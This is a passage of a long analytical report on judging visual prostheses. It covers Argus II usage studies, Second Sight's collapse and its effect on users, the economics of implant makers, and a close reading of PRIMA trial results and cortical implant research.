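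The researchers then led each person along a path of 2.5 metres, a turn and another 2 metres, with the lamp beside the second stretch. They took the person back to the start and asked them to repeat the walk. With the implant, three of the four were less consistent than with no vision at all, and all four ended up further from the right spot on average. Sighted volunteers wearing goggles that restricted their view to roughly what Argus II offers did benefit from seeing the lamp, but without any vision they were less consistent than the implant users. The implant users had been blind for between 15 and 52 years and had become very good at tracking their own movements, so the implant gave them worse information than they already had.

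In a second task, people had to find their own way straight back to the start, which was harder to do from memory of their movements. Two of the four improved with the implant. It may therefore help where a blind person's other skills are less reliable, though a test of four people in one room is only weak evidence of that. All four said they tended not to use it for getting around in daily life.

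An earlier review by Paraskevoudi and Pezaris, *Eye Movement Compensation and Spatial Updating in Visual Prosthetics* (2019), suggests that Argus II patients did better on mobility tests with the system on mainly because the tests were easy. A trial could check this by letting patients keep their canes and testing them on an unfamiliar route with the implant on and off.

### What usage counts miss

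Some people value an implant for reasons that have little to do with practical tasks. Recipients told Erickson-Davis and Korzybska about the pleasure of watching leaves shimmer and, in one case, of finding out how tall the Louvre pyramid was, which was built after that person lost their sight. An Orion user switched his implant on for birthday candles, fireworks and baseball games. In *Assessment of the Electronic Retinal Implant Alpha AMS in Restoring Vision* (Edwards, Cottriall and colleagues, 2018), people with the implant described Christmas lights and the outline of a Scottish mountain against the setting sun.

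A survey would record the birthday candles as "yearly" use, which doesn't measure how much they meant to him. Other benefits are small but hard to get any other way. An Argus II user who had otherwise given up on the device said it might still keep him from talking to an empty chair by showing him that someone had left the table, which a cane cannot do.

These accounts are good evidence that artificial sight can matter to people who rarely use it, but weaker evidence that it gives them a usable capability. Publicity can easily obscure the difference. One Argus II user recalled advertisements showing people skiing, and found within months that the device was very limited. A recipient in the French and British study used his implant only for skiing, but he followed a partner down the slope and wanted the implant for the extra sensation.

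Everyone Erickson-Davis and Korzybska spoke to wanted to be considered for the next generation of implants, even those who were disappointed with the current one. Many held back complaints for fear of spoiling their chances. Part of the attraction was the trial itself, which gave them a purpose and a team who valued their help, whether or not the device worked well. A company should be careful about treating their enthusiasm as a sign of demand, because a customer who buys the implant gets the operation and the glasses but may not get the team.

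## Asking whether the implant and its maker will last

Someone who buys an implant still depends on the company that made it. The company supplies spare glasses and batteries, adjusts the settings and tells doctors which scans are safe. Since an implant may stay in the body for life, an evaluator should ask how long the electronics will work and whether the company can afford to support them for that long.

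### How long the hardware works

Second Sight's *Form 10-K* for 2019, its annual report to investors, stated that people had had Argus II for an average of nearly four years and that several still used it after ten. That average is a poor measure of how long an implant lasts, because it includes people who had only just had the operation. The company's warranty covered the implant for only three years, the glasses and processor for two, and the batteries for three months.

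Ramirez and colleagues give Argus II a life of around five years and call it unreliable for lifetime use. That looks too low as a typical figure, because five years into the main trial, two of the 30 implants had failed and surgeons had removed all or part of three others. The German Alpha AMS probably did last about five years, since that estimate comes from people close to its maker, Retina Implant AG (Zrenner, Rubow and Stett, 2019, *The challenge to meet the expectations of patients, ophthalmologists and public health care systems*). In *Optic chip with a long service life*, the company celebrated a single chip that still worked after 50 months.

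Even ten years is short for some patients. Jeroen Perk, from the Netherlands, received Argus II at 36. If each implant lasted a decade, he would need four replacements to reach 86, each requiring another operation on his retina. Barbara Campbell's implant lasted four years. It beeped and shut down in 2013 while she was changing trains in a New York subway station, and Second Sight's repairs failed. She left it in her eye because she thought another operation was too risky.

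### Second Sight, from approval to auction

Robert Greenberg, an engineer who had also trained in medicine, founded Second Sight with three others in 1998. The company began selling Argus II in Europe at the end of 2011. The FDA approved the device on 13 February 2013, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* (2013), and American sales began the next year at about $150,000 per system. Greenberg said this was about five times the price of other devices that stimulate nerves.

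Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval, according to Powell and Zhou (2026) in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*. It fell far short, with published totals ranging from "more than 350" to about 400, the figure Zhou and colleagues give. In 2015 the company started a trial in age-related macular degeneration, a much more common disease, but it dropped Argus II before winning American approval for that use.

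Second Sight began to withdraw from Argus II in October 2018, when it stopped supporting new implants in Turkey, Iran, Russia and Singapore. It had entered Singapore only that year. On 10 May 2019 the board decided to suspend production and move its staff and factory to Orion, the cortical implant. The company said that Argus II had a limited market and that Orion's early results were encouraging. The chief executive expected Orion's sales to be "orders of magnitude greater", according to Eyewire News' *Second Sight to Accelerate Development of Orion Visual Cortical Prosthesis System*.

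The main source for what followed is an investigation by the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for *IEEE Spectrum*, which StatNano reposted. On 18 July 2019, Second Sight wrote to Argus II users, promising to keep "a full team" of customer care and rehabilitation specialists and saying it had secured the users' supplies. But in its annual report, the company told investors of "limited product support" and of spending as little as possible on Argus II. One former engineer said that after the letter the company "didn't really support the basic Argus".

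On 30 March 2020 Second Sight announced that it intended to wind down. It laid off 84 of its 108 employees, according to BioWorld, and within weeks most of its equipment was up for auction, including laptops and shelves. The company said the pandemic had made it impossible to raise money. The pandemic may well have ended its last chance of a rescue, but Second Sight was already in trouble. Its operations used $27.6 million in 2019, and it ended the year with working capital of $6.2 million, enough for about twelve weeks at that rate. In its previous rescue, in February 2019, companies controlled by its chairman, Gregg Williams, bought about 87% of the shares on offer, for some $30 million.

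Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021 and merged in August 2022 with Nano Precision Medical, a start-up working on drug-releasing implants. The start-up's founder, Adam Mendelsohn, was the son of a Second Sight director, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. The merged company, Vivani Medical, moved the vision technology into a subsidiary called Cortigent.

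In 2023 Cortigent had 14 staff, a dwindling stock of spare parts and no plans to improve the retinal implant, according to a later *Spectrum* article reposted by StatNano (2023). Its position has stayed weak. According to Neurotech Reports, Cortigent filed for a stock market listing in 2023 but never completed it, and its parent company, Vivani, scheduled a spin-off for 2025 but withdrew it. Vivani has since agreed a deal with ClearOne, largely for ClearOne's Nasdaq listing. ClearOne had already sold its audiovisual business and had $220,000 in unrestricted cash at the end of 2025.

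### What the collapse meant for users

Second Sight did not tell its users that it had laid off most of its staff. Ross Doerr, who got his implant in 2019, found out when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. He had recently heard that he would get a software upgrade, and she told him it was cancelled.

Doerr then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. The scanner's magnetic field can interact with Argus II, so hospitals had instructions to contact Second Sight first, but nobody answered. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, but he told the reporters that he still did not know whether he had a tumour. He later had to phone and email repeatedly to get someone to reassure his dentist about an X-ray. In a radio interview, *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark As Its Startup Struggles* (2022),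 he said he had learned that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

Perk had been using Argus II for up to nine hours a day, far more than anyone in the small studies of home use. In November 2020 his processor fell off his belt and shattered. He asked other European users for help. A patient who had given up on the device and a doctor with a spare processor responded, and by February 2021 he could use his implant again.

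The reporters explain in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* (2022) that they traced users partly through old, glowing news stories. Their interviews are therefore weak evidence of how much the average recipient used Argus II, but better evidence of the harm of losing support, which is greatest for people who had come to rely on the device. Their enquiries also prompted Second Sight to write to American users and their surgeons to say that it had some spare glasses and processors, which most users apparently had not known.

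Expected upgrades had been part of Argus II's appeal. During tests in 2016 and 2017, Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, heard about software that would raise the effective number of pixels from 60 to about 250. Other users heard about thermal cameras and face recognition. A new set of glasses with a faster processor, Argus 2s, got as far as European approval and conditional American approval. Anyone who judged Argus II by its expected improvements would have counted several that never reached patients.

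The collapse also left researchers with less evidence. Second Sight had been following new recipients in *New Enrollment Post-Approval Study of the Argus® II Retinal Prosthesis System*. The company stopped the study at 53 participants because it no longer made the device, and the FDA accepted this in October 2021.

### What each implant earned and cost

Second Sight's accounts for its last two years of sales show how far Argus II was from paying for itself.

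| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Implants worldwide | 69 | 28 |
| Implants in the United States | 34 | 16 |
| Revenue per implant | $108,000 | $130,000 |
| Net sales | $6.9 million | $3.4 million |
| Cost of sales | $4.9 million | $2.2 million |
| Research and development | $10.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Clinical and regulatory work | $4.6 million | $3.4 million |
| Sales and marketing | $11.3 million | $6.1 million |
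| General and administrative | $10.7 million | $9.2 million |
| Net loss | $35.1 million | $33.6 million |

In 2018 the company spent about $164,000 on sales and marketing for every implant, which is more than it received for one. To break even, it needed

implants per year = yearly running costs / (revenue per implant − cost of making one)

Second Sight's running costs in 2018, excluding the cost of sales, were $36.6 million. Each implant brought in about $31,000 more than it cost, so the company would have had to sell almost 1,200 a year to break even, 17 times as many as it sold.

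That estimate is too harsh, because a busier factory would have made each implant more cheaply. Mark Humayun, who co-invented the device, put the "very, very basic cost" of making one at $10,000 (Morgan, 2014). At that cost, break-even falls to about 370 implants a year. Much of the research money was going to Orion by then, so it is fair to exclude research and clinical spending too, which lowers break-even to about 225. That is still more than three times the sales of 2018, even though every assumption favours the company.

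Market research that Second Sight commissioned found that only about 1,500 Americans were blind enough from retinitis pigmentosa to qualify for its implant. Selling one to each of them at the 2019 revenue of $130,000 per implant would have brought in $195 million. By 2019, investors had put in more than $260 million, and public bodies and other funders had given another $34 million in grants. Sales abroad could have helped, since the disease affects about 1.5 million people worldwide, compared with 100,000 in the United States, but the company had to negotiate payment country by country.

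Payment was also a problem in the United States. Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covered most of these patients, paid an average of $152,500 in 2019 for the implant and the operation together, and hospitals kept part of that. Only eight of Medicare's twelve regional administrators had agreed to cover Argus II. Powell and Zhou put surgery and rehabilitation at $350,000 per patient on top of the device's price. That figure may rest on one user's estimate of $497,000 for everything, since it is almost exactly that total minus the device's price.

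### How the other makers ended

Retina Implant AG, the German maker of Alpha IMS and Alpha AMS, closed before Second Sight collapsed. It had started in 2003 and raised €26 million in 2016, according to the profile *Retina Implant AG*. Thirty people received Alpha AMS. On 19 March 2019 the shareholders voted to dissolve the company.

Retina Implant AG (2019) said it was closing because the hoped-for medical progress had not come and because Europe's regulators and health systems were hostile to innovation. It said most trial patients had found the experience positive, but the results were "too little to enable greater participation in society". Companies rarely say this about their own product. The complaint about regulators is easier to discount because it shifts some of the blame, but Zrenner and colleagues support it by reporting that small changes to the implant needed new clinical trials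 and that individual German insurers hesitated to pay even though a general agreement was in place.

Zrenner had begun the research behind the implant in 1995, and Rubow worked for the company. They write that only 40 to 50% of patients had some benefit in typical daily tasks, and that nobody could predict which patients would benefit before the operation. This mattered commercially because surgeons could not offer the implant only to people likely to do well, so each buyer had to undergo an eye operation with roughly an even chance of benefiting. Zrenner and colleagues also blame smartphone apps, which had taken over some of the tasks an implant might have helped with.

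The French company Pixium Vision won European approval for its IRIS II implant in 2016 and dropped it in 2018, after some of the implants had stopped working early. It turned to PRIMA, which it had licensed from Stanford University. In 2021 it agreed to combine with Second Sight, but the deal did not go through. By January 2024 Pixium was in receivership, with its main PRIMA trial still running. Pixium Vision (2024) warned shareholders that they would get nothing back from a sale. On 31 January a Paris court rejected the only plan then before it, from a company controlled by the investment firm Priveterra Capital, and put Pixium into liquidation. Pixium announced the decision two days later.

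Science Corporation then bought PRIMA for an undisclosed sum (EMDT, 2024). Two years later, the implant had European approval. A forecaster who had concluded from Pixium's insolvency that PRIMA had failed would have been wrong, because the company ran out of money before the main results were published.

Optobionics also dissolved. In its last trial, eyes implanted with its silicon chip had done no better than untreated eyes. Alan Chow later reacquired the company's name, according to *Visual prostheses companies* (2016), a list kept by researchers in Tübingen.

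### Too little benefit, too few patients or bad management

People who were close to these companies explain the failures differently, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for the next device.

| Explanation | A better implant for the same patients | A similar implant for many more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Too little benefit | More people want it and keep using it | Few of them want it |
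| Too few patients | It still loses money unless costs fall | It could support a company |
| Bad management | It depends who runs the company | It depends who runs the company |

Greenberg, who had left the board in 2018, thought the decision to drop Argus II was understandable because the market had "turned out to be smaller than we had thought". The accounts support him, but the small market can't be the only reason, because most people who qualified for the implant never bought it. Even if all of the roughly 350 recipients had been American, and many were not, they would have made up less than a quarter of the 1,500 Americans who qualified.

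Some of the others could not get insurance cover or were not fit for surgery, and few surgeons knew the operation, an obstacle Powell and Zhou emphasise. But the implant's weak benefit probably put off many. Linda Kirk, the subject of a hopeful news story in 2017, found the implant more distracting than helpful and stopped using it after a couple of years. Aries Arditi, one of the trial's principal investigators, came to feel that Second Sight was selling to people "who were relying on hope rather than proven performance". He says the company would not let him publish a study showing weaknesses in the vision the implant gave. The company says it disagreed with his analysis and discouraged publication.

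The case against the managers is stronger on how they treated users than on why the product failed. Second Sight, Retina Implant and Pixium had different managers, investors and designs, yet all three gave up their approved implants within about a year of each other. Bad luck or incompetence could explain one failure, but three so close together suggest a common cause. Management does explain why Retina Implant closed while it could still afford to do so in an orderly way, whereas Second Sight carried on until it could no longer answer phone calls.

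Powell and Zhou make a better argument about strategy. Second Sight chose a rare disease partly because the humanitarian exemption would spare it large trials, but the disease's rarity also made the market too small to repay the investment. Powell and Zhou prefer the approach of Onward Medical, which makes stimulators for spinal cord injury and, before finishing trials of its implant, sold a version that needs no surgery. It is hard to see what the equivalent would have been for a retinal implant.

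The effects of benefit and market size are hard to separate because sales depend on the number of people who qualify multiplied by the share who want the device. For Argus II, both were small. Doubling the share would have raised 2018 sales to about 140, still short of the most generous break-even figure. Breaking even would also have required a much larger group of patients or far lower costs.

PRIMA is a poor test of whether Argus II sold badly because too few patients were eligible or because it helped them too little. PRIMA offers sharper vision and also treats a far more common disease, so if it sells well, either change could be the reason. Daniel Palanker, the Stanford professor who invented it, is sure that the quality of vision matters more: "If you provide crappy vision, there will be very few" patients. Orion would be a better test, because Second Sight described its performance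 as comparable to that of Argus II but estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 Americans might qualify for it, 33 to 67 times as many as for Argus II. If Orion reached the market and few people wanted it, too little benefit would be the likelier explanation for Argus II's poor sales as well.

### Who looks after an implant when its maker has gone

Anders Sandberg, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, compares Argus II users to people whose smart-home gadgets stop working when the manufacturer loses interest, and asks what a company owes when the gadget has become part of someone's body. Harris said in the radio interview that it was unclear who had legal responsibility for supporting the users. The FDA's approval of the device did not cover the finances of the company that made it.

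One proposal is technology escrow, in which the company deposits its designs, software and safety data with a third party, which releases them to hospitals or another manufacturer if the company fails. Escrow would have helped Doerr most, because his doctors needed only information about MRI scans. It would have helped Perk somewhat, since a workshop with the drawings could have built him a new processor, though a single unit would have been expensive. It would not have helped Campbell, because the implant itself used specialised parts made in small numbers, and the plans would have been little use without a factory and a surgeon willing to operate again.

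Another is insurance, or a fund that the company pays into with each sale. As a rough illustration, if supporting 350 users took five people costing $150,000 a year each, the total would be $750,000 a year, or about $2,100 per user. Ten years of support would cost about $21,000 per user, roughly a sixth of what Second Sight received for an implant in 2019. Replacing failed implants would cost far more. The money has to be set aside at the time of the operation and kept out of reach of the company's creditors, because an insurer would be unlikely to cover a company whose auditors doubt that it can survive the year.

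Both schemes would add to the cost of a product that was already losing money, and some developers would probably say that a strict rule would have kept Argus II off the market. Perk, who has no regrets, might be sorry about that, but Benjamin Spencer might not be. He was delighted at first with the Orion implant he received in 2018. After Second Sight collapsed, he planned to have it removed when the study ended, and said he probably would not have signed up if he had known what would happen.

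Telling patients that the maker might collapse takes almost no effort. Andre Witkin, who directs clinical research at Tufts Medical Center, said that doctors had not discussed this with their patients because "I don't think it crossed any of our minds". Second Sight recorded revenue for nine implants in the first quarter of 2019 (Second Sight, 2019) and for 26 over the whole year. So some people probably still had the operation after 10 May, by which time the board had decided to stop making the device.

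## Two worked examples: the PRIMA retinal implant and the cortical implants

Most of the implants described so far have already succeeded or failed, but the outcomes of PRIMA and the newest cortical implants are still unknown. They therefore show how much an evaluator can work out in advance. The same five checks apply to both: what researchers observed and in whom, how much detail the design can convey, what the controls and tests could show, whether people use the implant at home, and whether the implant and its maker will last.

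### What the PRIMA trial measured

*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial of PRIMA. Surgeons at 17 sites in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people, whose average age was 79. The main measure of benefit was a gain of at least 0.2 logMAR, or ten letters on an eye chart, after 12 months. By then three of the 38 had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable for testing.

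Of the 32 people tested, 26 (81%) reached the target. The average gain with the PRIMA glasses on was 24.5 letters, according to a summary of the paper in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists. That is 0.49 logMAR, so the smallest letters a typical participant could read were about a third of their former size. One person gained 59 letters.

The six missing people make little difference to this result. The share would be 68% (26 of 38) if none of them had reached the target and 84% if all of them had. Holz and colleagues used multiple imputation, which estimates missing results from patterns in the known ones, and arrived at 80%.

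PRIMA starts from a much stronger first result than the older implants did. Holz and colleagues measured 32 patients, and their main conclusion, that acuity improved with the system on, needs hardly any inference, whereas Brindley and Lewin had to infer from one patient that a useful device would follow.

Half of the patients (19 of 38) had at least one serious adverse event related to the surgery or the device within a year, and there were 26 such events in total. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, with six cases, all of which resolved. There were also five breaks at the edge of the retina, four bleeds under the retina and three holes through the macula. "Serious" is a regulatory category, and Nitish Mehta, an ophthalmologist at NYU Langone who took no part in the trial, told Retinal Physician that only four of the events were severe.

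Twenty-one of the 26 events happened within two months of surgery, and 20 of those 21 resolved within two months. When Science Corp. announced the results in October 2025, it wrote that the events "occurred primarily within the first two months" and that "95% of these resolved". The 95% covers only the 21 early events, though a reader could easily take it to cover all 26. The 20 early events that resolved within two months are 77% of the full 26.

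The area of dead retina also grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes over the year, compared with 2.5 in eyes without an implant. The difference of 6 square millimetres is one and a half times the area of the chip. The investigators attributed the growth in treated eyes to the surgery. Average acuity in side vision did not get worse, but these patients rely on the retina around the blind patch, and the average could hold steady even if a few of them lost some side vision.

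### The chip's own resolution and the zoom

In the trial, the implant's resolution without magnification averaged logMAR 1.32 (20/417), which is the limit set by the spacing of PRIMA's pixels. With the zoom on, some participants read letters as small as 20/42.

The glasses can magnify the picture up to 12 times, and magnifying it about ten times turns 20/417 into 20/42 without any improvement in the chip or the retina. News stories that quote only the 20/42 figure overstate how sharp the implant's picture is.

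Magnification narrows the field of view. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, so at tenfold zoom it shows 0.7 degrees of the scene. On a page held 40 cm away, this is a window about 5 mm wide, enough for two or three letters of ordinary print. A clinician on the project told the BrightFocus Foundation, in *Can Retinal Implants Restore Vision?*, that patients could read again, but "not fast, not quickly". The same clinician recalled a French patient who had read to her granddaughter for the first time in over ten years. An acuity score doesn't measure reading speed or what it means to a patient to read again.

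### Would a magnifier do as well?

PRIMA's trial had no control group, and everyone knew who had the implant. Its results can still show whether the chip itself improved vision. Optobionics failed on that question because its patients had improved in places the chip could not reach. With the PRIMA glasses off, acuity was the same as before surgery, so neither the operation nor a general improvement in the retina explains the gain. Thirty of the 32 people tested could see through the chip in the part of the visual field where they had been blind. Their resolution also matched the pixel size, and it is hard to see how practice or enthusiasm could cause that.

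However, the trial does not separate the effect of the chip from that of the zoom. To enter, patients needed an acuity of 1.2 or worse in the treated eye. Without magnification, the chip's acuity is 1.32, slightly worse than the best of them already had with their side vision. The letters patients gained on the chart must therefore come largely from the zoom and contrast enhancement, which the trial did not offer for their natural sight.

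Magnification helps natural sight too. Someone whose side vision is 20/400 could in theory read 20/40 letters through a tenfold magnifier, matching the best result with PRIMA. An electronic magnifier costs a tiny fraction of the implant's price and needs no surgery. Many people with this disease already own one.

Holz and colleagues reply that a magnifier or an implanted telescope enlarges the image so that it spills past the blind patch onto healthy retina, whereas PRIMA puts an image inside the blind patch and leaves side vision as it was. This could matter a great deal for reading, because retina away from the centre is bad at separating closely spaced letters, even large ones, and people find it tiring to keep looking slightly to one side of a word. The argument is plausible, but it is about how people read, and the trial mainly measured which letters they could name.

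A direct comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could give each participant a good electronic magnifier and time to practise with it, then measure reading speed and errors on unfamiliar text with the magnifier, with PRIMA and with both. If participants read better with PRIMA than with the magnifier, that would be stronger evidence for the implant than another year of chart scores. If they read worse, some patients would still want the implant for seeing faces or a clock across the room, but the case for it as a reading aid would be weak.

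### From letters on a chart to reading at home

At 12 months, 84% of participants reported using PRIMA at home to read letters, numbers or words. Nobody could say as much for Argus II. But the figure would count anyone who had read anything at home with the implant, whether they once made out the number on a parcel or read a novel. José-Alain Sahel, a senior author of the trial paper, said that some patients were reading pages in a book, but did not say how many.

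The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The company's announcements changed "letters, numbers, or words" to "letters, numbers, and words". By July 2026, TechSpot's *A new brain-computer implant is helping blind seniors see again* (2026) was reporting that 84% of patients had "regained the ability to read". Nobody invented anything, but patients' own reports that they could read at least a letter were now being presented as the ability to read.

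A smaller share of participants, 69%, reported medium or high satisfaction. If both percentages refer to the 32 people tested, 27 read something at home and 22 were at least moderately satisfied. So at least five people could read something with the implant but rated their satisfaction below medium.

It is not yet known whether the implant improves quality of life, though some reports suggest that the trial answered this. Scientific American's *Retinal Implant Allows People with Blindness to Read Again in Small Trial* stated below its headline that the implant had not improved quality of life. But according to Retinal Physician, the researchers did not assess the change from baseline on their questionnaire about the effects of poor sight, and they doubted that it could detect changes in people who see so little.

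There is also no published record of how many hours a week people wear the glasses. Frank Brodie, the company's medical director for vision, told Retinal Physician that patients need significant rehabilitation, partly because they must learn to aim their gaze so that the infrared light lands on the chip. The company is developing glasses that track the pupil, which should make this easier. Until those exist, an evaluator should judge the glasses that patients have now, since several of the upgrades that Argus II users heard about never arrived.

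Brodie also contrasted PRIMA with Argus II, but he was too harsh in saying that Argus II did not let patients distinguish letters "of any size". Six people in the Argus II trial identified small letters, although slowly. PRIMA still has a real advantage, because reading letters is common with PRIMA and was the exception with Argus II.

### Three years after surgery

In October 2026 Science Corp. (2026) announced results from 36 months after surgery. Of the people measured, 78% had gained at least 0.3 logMAR (15 letters), and the average gain was 29 letters. Max Hodak, the chief executive, said that PRIMA was "working better at month 36 than it did at month six".

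The 78% is 14 people out of 18. Surgeons had implanted 38, so 20 had no result. If q is the share of those 20 who would have reached the threshold, the share for everyone is

share of all 38 = (14 + 20q) / 38

This is 37% if q is 0 and 89% if q is 1. The overall figure would reach half if five of the 20 had kept a gain of that size.

The threshold was also stricter than the 0.2 logMAR used for the main result at 12 months, so the difference between 81% and 78% is not evidence of a small decline. In an analysis that the investigators added after the trial, the 12-month figure for the stricter threshold was also 78%.

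| | 12 months, at least 0.2 logMAR | 12 months, at least 0.3 logMAR | 36 months, at least 0.3 logMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People measured | 32 | 32 | 18 |
| People who reached the threshold | 26 | 25 | 14 |
| Share of those measured | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Share of all 38 if everyone missing failed | 68% | 66% | 37% |
| Share of all 38 if everyone missing succeeded | 84% | 82% | 89% |

Both extremes are unlikely. The upper one is impossible if success means still having the sight three years later, because three of the 38 people died in the first year. Counting them as failures lowers the upper figure to 82%, and leaving them out gives a range of 40 to 89% of the other 35. Leaving them out makes sense for judging the implant, which doesn't cause death from old age, but a 79-year-old deciding whether to have the operation might reasonably want to know how many people got three years of use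 out of it.

The company did not explain why people were missing, and the reason matters more than the arithmetic. According to its announcement, 27 people could be assessed for safety at 36 months, but only 18 for efficacy. Given their ages, death or frailty probably explains some of the 11 in neither group, but it does not easily explain the nine whose safety the team could assess but whose vision it did not report. They may have missed one appointment, been too ill for a long eye test, or stopped using the glasses. The success rate among the 27 would be 52% if all nine had lost the benefit and 85% if all nine had kept it.

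The rise in the average gain is open to a similar doubt, because it could come entirely from weaker performers dropping out, with nobody's sight improving after month 12. The average gain was 24.5 letters among 32 people at 12 months and 29 letters among 18 people at 36 months. Suppose the 18 were all among the 32 and had already gained an average of 29 letters at 12 months. The other 14 would then have gained an average of 18.7, which is an unremarkable difference between two halves of a small group. The company could settle the question by publishing the 12-month scores of the same 18 people.

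Some of the three-year evidence is more solid. At least 14 people still had a large gain, so the chip can work in an eye for that long. Three serious adverse events occurred after the first year. The company attributed none of them to the device alone, which leaves open the possibility that the surgery contributed. *Histological findings after subretinal implantation of the PRIMA photovoltaic array* (2026) is also reassuring. It reports little scarring or inflammation around the chip in retinal tissue examined seven weeks and 18 months after implantation. The retina above the chip was mostly as healthy as in the other eye, with some limited patches of wasting at 18 months. Those patches are worth watching because the chip depends on the cells there.

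### Approval, the first sale and the price

DEKRA, one of the private bodies that certify medical devices for the European market, gave PRIMA European approval in July 2026. Science Corp. announced at the same time that it was applying for reimbursement country by country. In *Learn More About PRIMA*, Science Corp. lists ten certified centres that will offer the operation.

The first patient to receive the retinal chip after its approval was an 80-year-old woman in Lübeck, Germany. Faßnacht-Lee (2026), in *Makuladegeneration*, reported in mid-October that her doctors expected her to read medium-sized letters again after intensive training. Three weeks later, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Erstmals nach Zulassung Netzhautchip gegen geografische Atrophie eingesetzt* (2026) reported that her visual acuity had risen markedly. Her case shows that a hospital can implant the chip outside a trial. Salvatore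 Grisanti, who directs the eye clinic, said she was especially motivated and wanted most of all to read. Choosing such a patient for a first operation makes sense, but it makes her result a poor guide to the average patient's.

Hodak has estimated that each procedure will initially cost about $200,000. The largest open commercial question is whether insurers will pay this. The trial does not show what PRIMA adds to a magnifier, which insurers may want to know.

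PRIMA's regulatory status in the United States is less clear than some reports suggest. TechSpot wrote that the company had applied for full approval. On its own page from the same week, the company said only that it was working with the FDA and that PRIMA had Breakthrough Device and Humanitarian Use designations. By October the company described American approval as pending.

The humanitarian route fits poorly with the business plan. It is now limited to conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, while the company's announcements of the trial results and the approval cite more than five million people worldwide with geographic atrophy. The figures can both be right, because this version of the chip is for a subset whose sight loss is severe, but investors should then judge the market by that subset. Even so, at $200,000 each, a few thousand patients a year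 would bring in far more than Argus II ever did, and PRIMA could survive on a small share of them.

The company that previously owned PRIMA failed. The current owner has raised a great deal of money, which makes a sudden collapse less likely for a few years, but a 79-year-old patient could need replacement glasses for a decade or more. No public document sets out who would supply them if the company failed.

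### Letters drawn on the cortex

Research on cortical implants is at a much earlier stage, and its best results come from the laboratory. In 2020 Beauchamp, Yoshor and colleagues reported tracing letters for people with electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. The team activated the electrodes one after another so that the phosphene moved along the path of the letter, like a finger tracing a letter on someone's palm. They could also place a phosphene between two neighbouring electrodes by splitting the current between them, which made the movement smoother.

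Both sighted and blind participants recognised the traced shapes, and a blind participant identified up to 86 a minute, about ten times the 8.5 characters a minute reported for Brindley's implant. At five letters to a word, that would be about 17 words a minute, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the participants were choosing from a small set of shapes they had learned to expect. The experimenters also supplied the shapes directly. A processor working from a camera would first have to find the outline to trace in a cluttered scene.

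In the same year Chen, Roelfsema and colleagues published an experiment with two monkeys and 1,024 electrodes, which penetrated the cortex instead of resting on it. When they stimulated groups of electrodes together, the monkeys recognised simple shapes, movements and letters straight away. This seems to contradict the results with surface electrodes. The most likely explanation is that penetrating electrodes need much less current and produce smaller phosphenes, which interfere less with one another. The monkeys were also sighted and had learned the task with real images first, and they could not describe what the letters looked like. The visual cortex of a person who has been blind for 20 years is different from theirs.

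Fernández and colleagues (2021) implanted 96 penetrating electrodes in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years, and removed them after six months without complications. When they stimulated several electrodes together, she could identify some letters and the edges of objects. This agrees with the monkey result and is the best evidence so far that a blind person's cortex can combine phosphenes from such electrodes into a shape. However, the study involved only one person, who identified only a few letters. Dobelle and Brindley also each had striking results with one patient, but results in later patients were often less impressive.

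These experiments add to what the field knew in 1976. There are now two ways of stimulating the cortex to produce a recognisable letter, and each has worked in more than one laboratory subject. None of the experiments tested a task that a blind person would do at home.

### Six people with Orion

Orion is the only cortical implant of this generation that people have lived with for years. Six blind people received it in a trial that began in 2018 and followed them for six years. Even if each of its 60 electrodes produced a separate phosphene, they could form only one letter on a five-by-seven grid and part of another. Orion was therefore never likely to be useful for reading, and its makers focused more on helping people find objects and notice movement.

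Four of the six later had the implant removed. This is the most informative figure in Orion's record, but its meaning depends on why the implants were removed. Surgeons may remove an experimental device because the study has ended, because it has caused a problem, or because its owner sees no reason to keep it. Benjamin Spencer planned to have his removed after the company collapsed, which reflects badly on the maker rather than on the artificial sight.

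Still, someone who relied on an implant every day would be reluctant to have it removed, whatever the state of the company. Perk, for example, went to great lengths to repair his Argus II. The two Orion users whom Nadolskis and colleagues interviewed made little use of theirs in daily activities. People can tolerate Orion for years, and some enjoy it, but the removals and interviews suggest that few depend on it.

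Even so, the six-year record is valuable because it covers everyone in the trial, including those who gave up, whereas Dobelle left no record of 16 paying patients. In the larger trial that Cortigent plans, the most informative measure would be how often people switch the device on after the first year, when the novelty has worn off and laboratory visits are less frequent.

### The third Illinois volunteer

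The Illinois device has many more electrodes than Orion, and they penetrate the cortex. In the first two volunteers, in 2022 and 2024, the surgeons decided where to put the modules during the operation. In the third, whose operation was announced on 29 October 2026, they targeted exact locations chosen beforehand, Philip Troyk told Laws. Placement matters because an electrode's position determines where the phosphene appears, and a cluster of phosphenes in one corner of the visual field is of little use.

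The number of electrodes, 544, is not a count of pixels. The electrodes come in 34 modules of 16 and are close together within each module. If the virtual-patient model is right about how much neighbouring phosphenes overlap, the number of usefully separate points could be nearer 34 than 544. The third volunteer's reports should show whether two electrodes in one module produce two spots or one.

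The early signs on safety are good. The operation takes about four hours, the volunteers went home the next day, and Troyk reported no lasting medical side effects in any of the three. But in a group of three, a complication that affects one patient in five would not appear about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Seizures have affected one in five of the people known to have had implants in this part of the brain (eight of 40).

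The team deserves credit for its modest claims, and says this phase is meant to test whether the device helps with tasks guided by sight. The slow pace is a greater concern. The project began in 2000 and has implanted one person every two years since 2022. At that rate, it would need more than 50 years to match the 30 patients of the Argus II trial. Sepehr Sani, the surgeon, called the third implantation an important step towards "a meaningful option" for patients. It may be, but the team has yet to gather evidence from patients' homes on whether the option is meaningful.

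### Blindsight's deadlines

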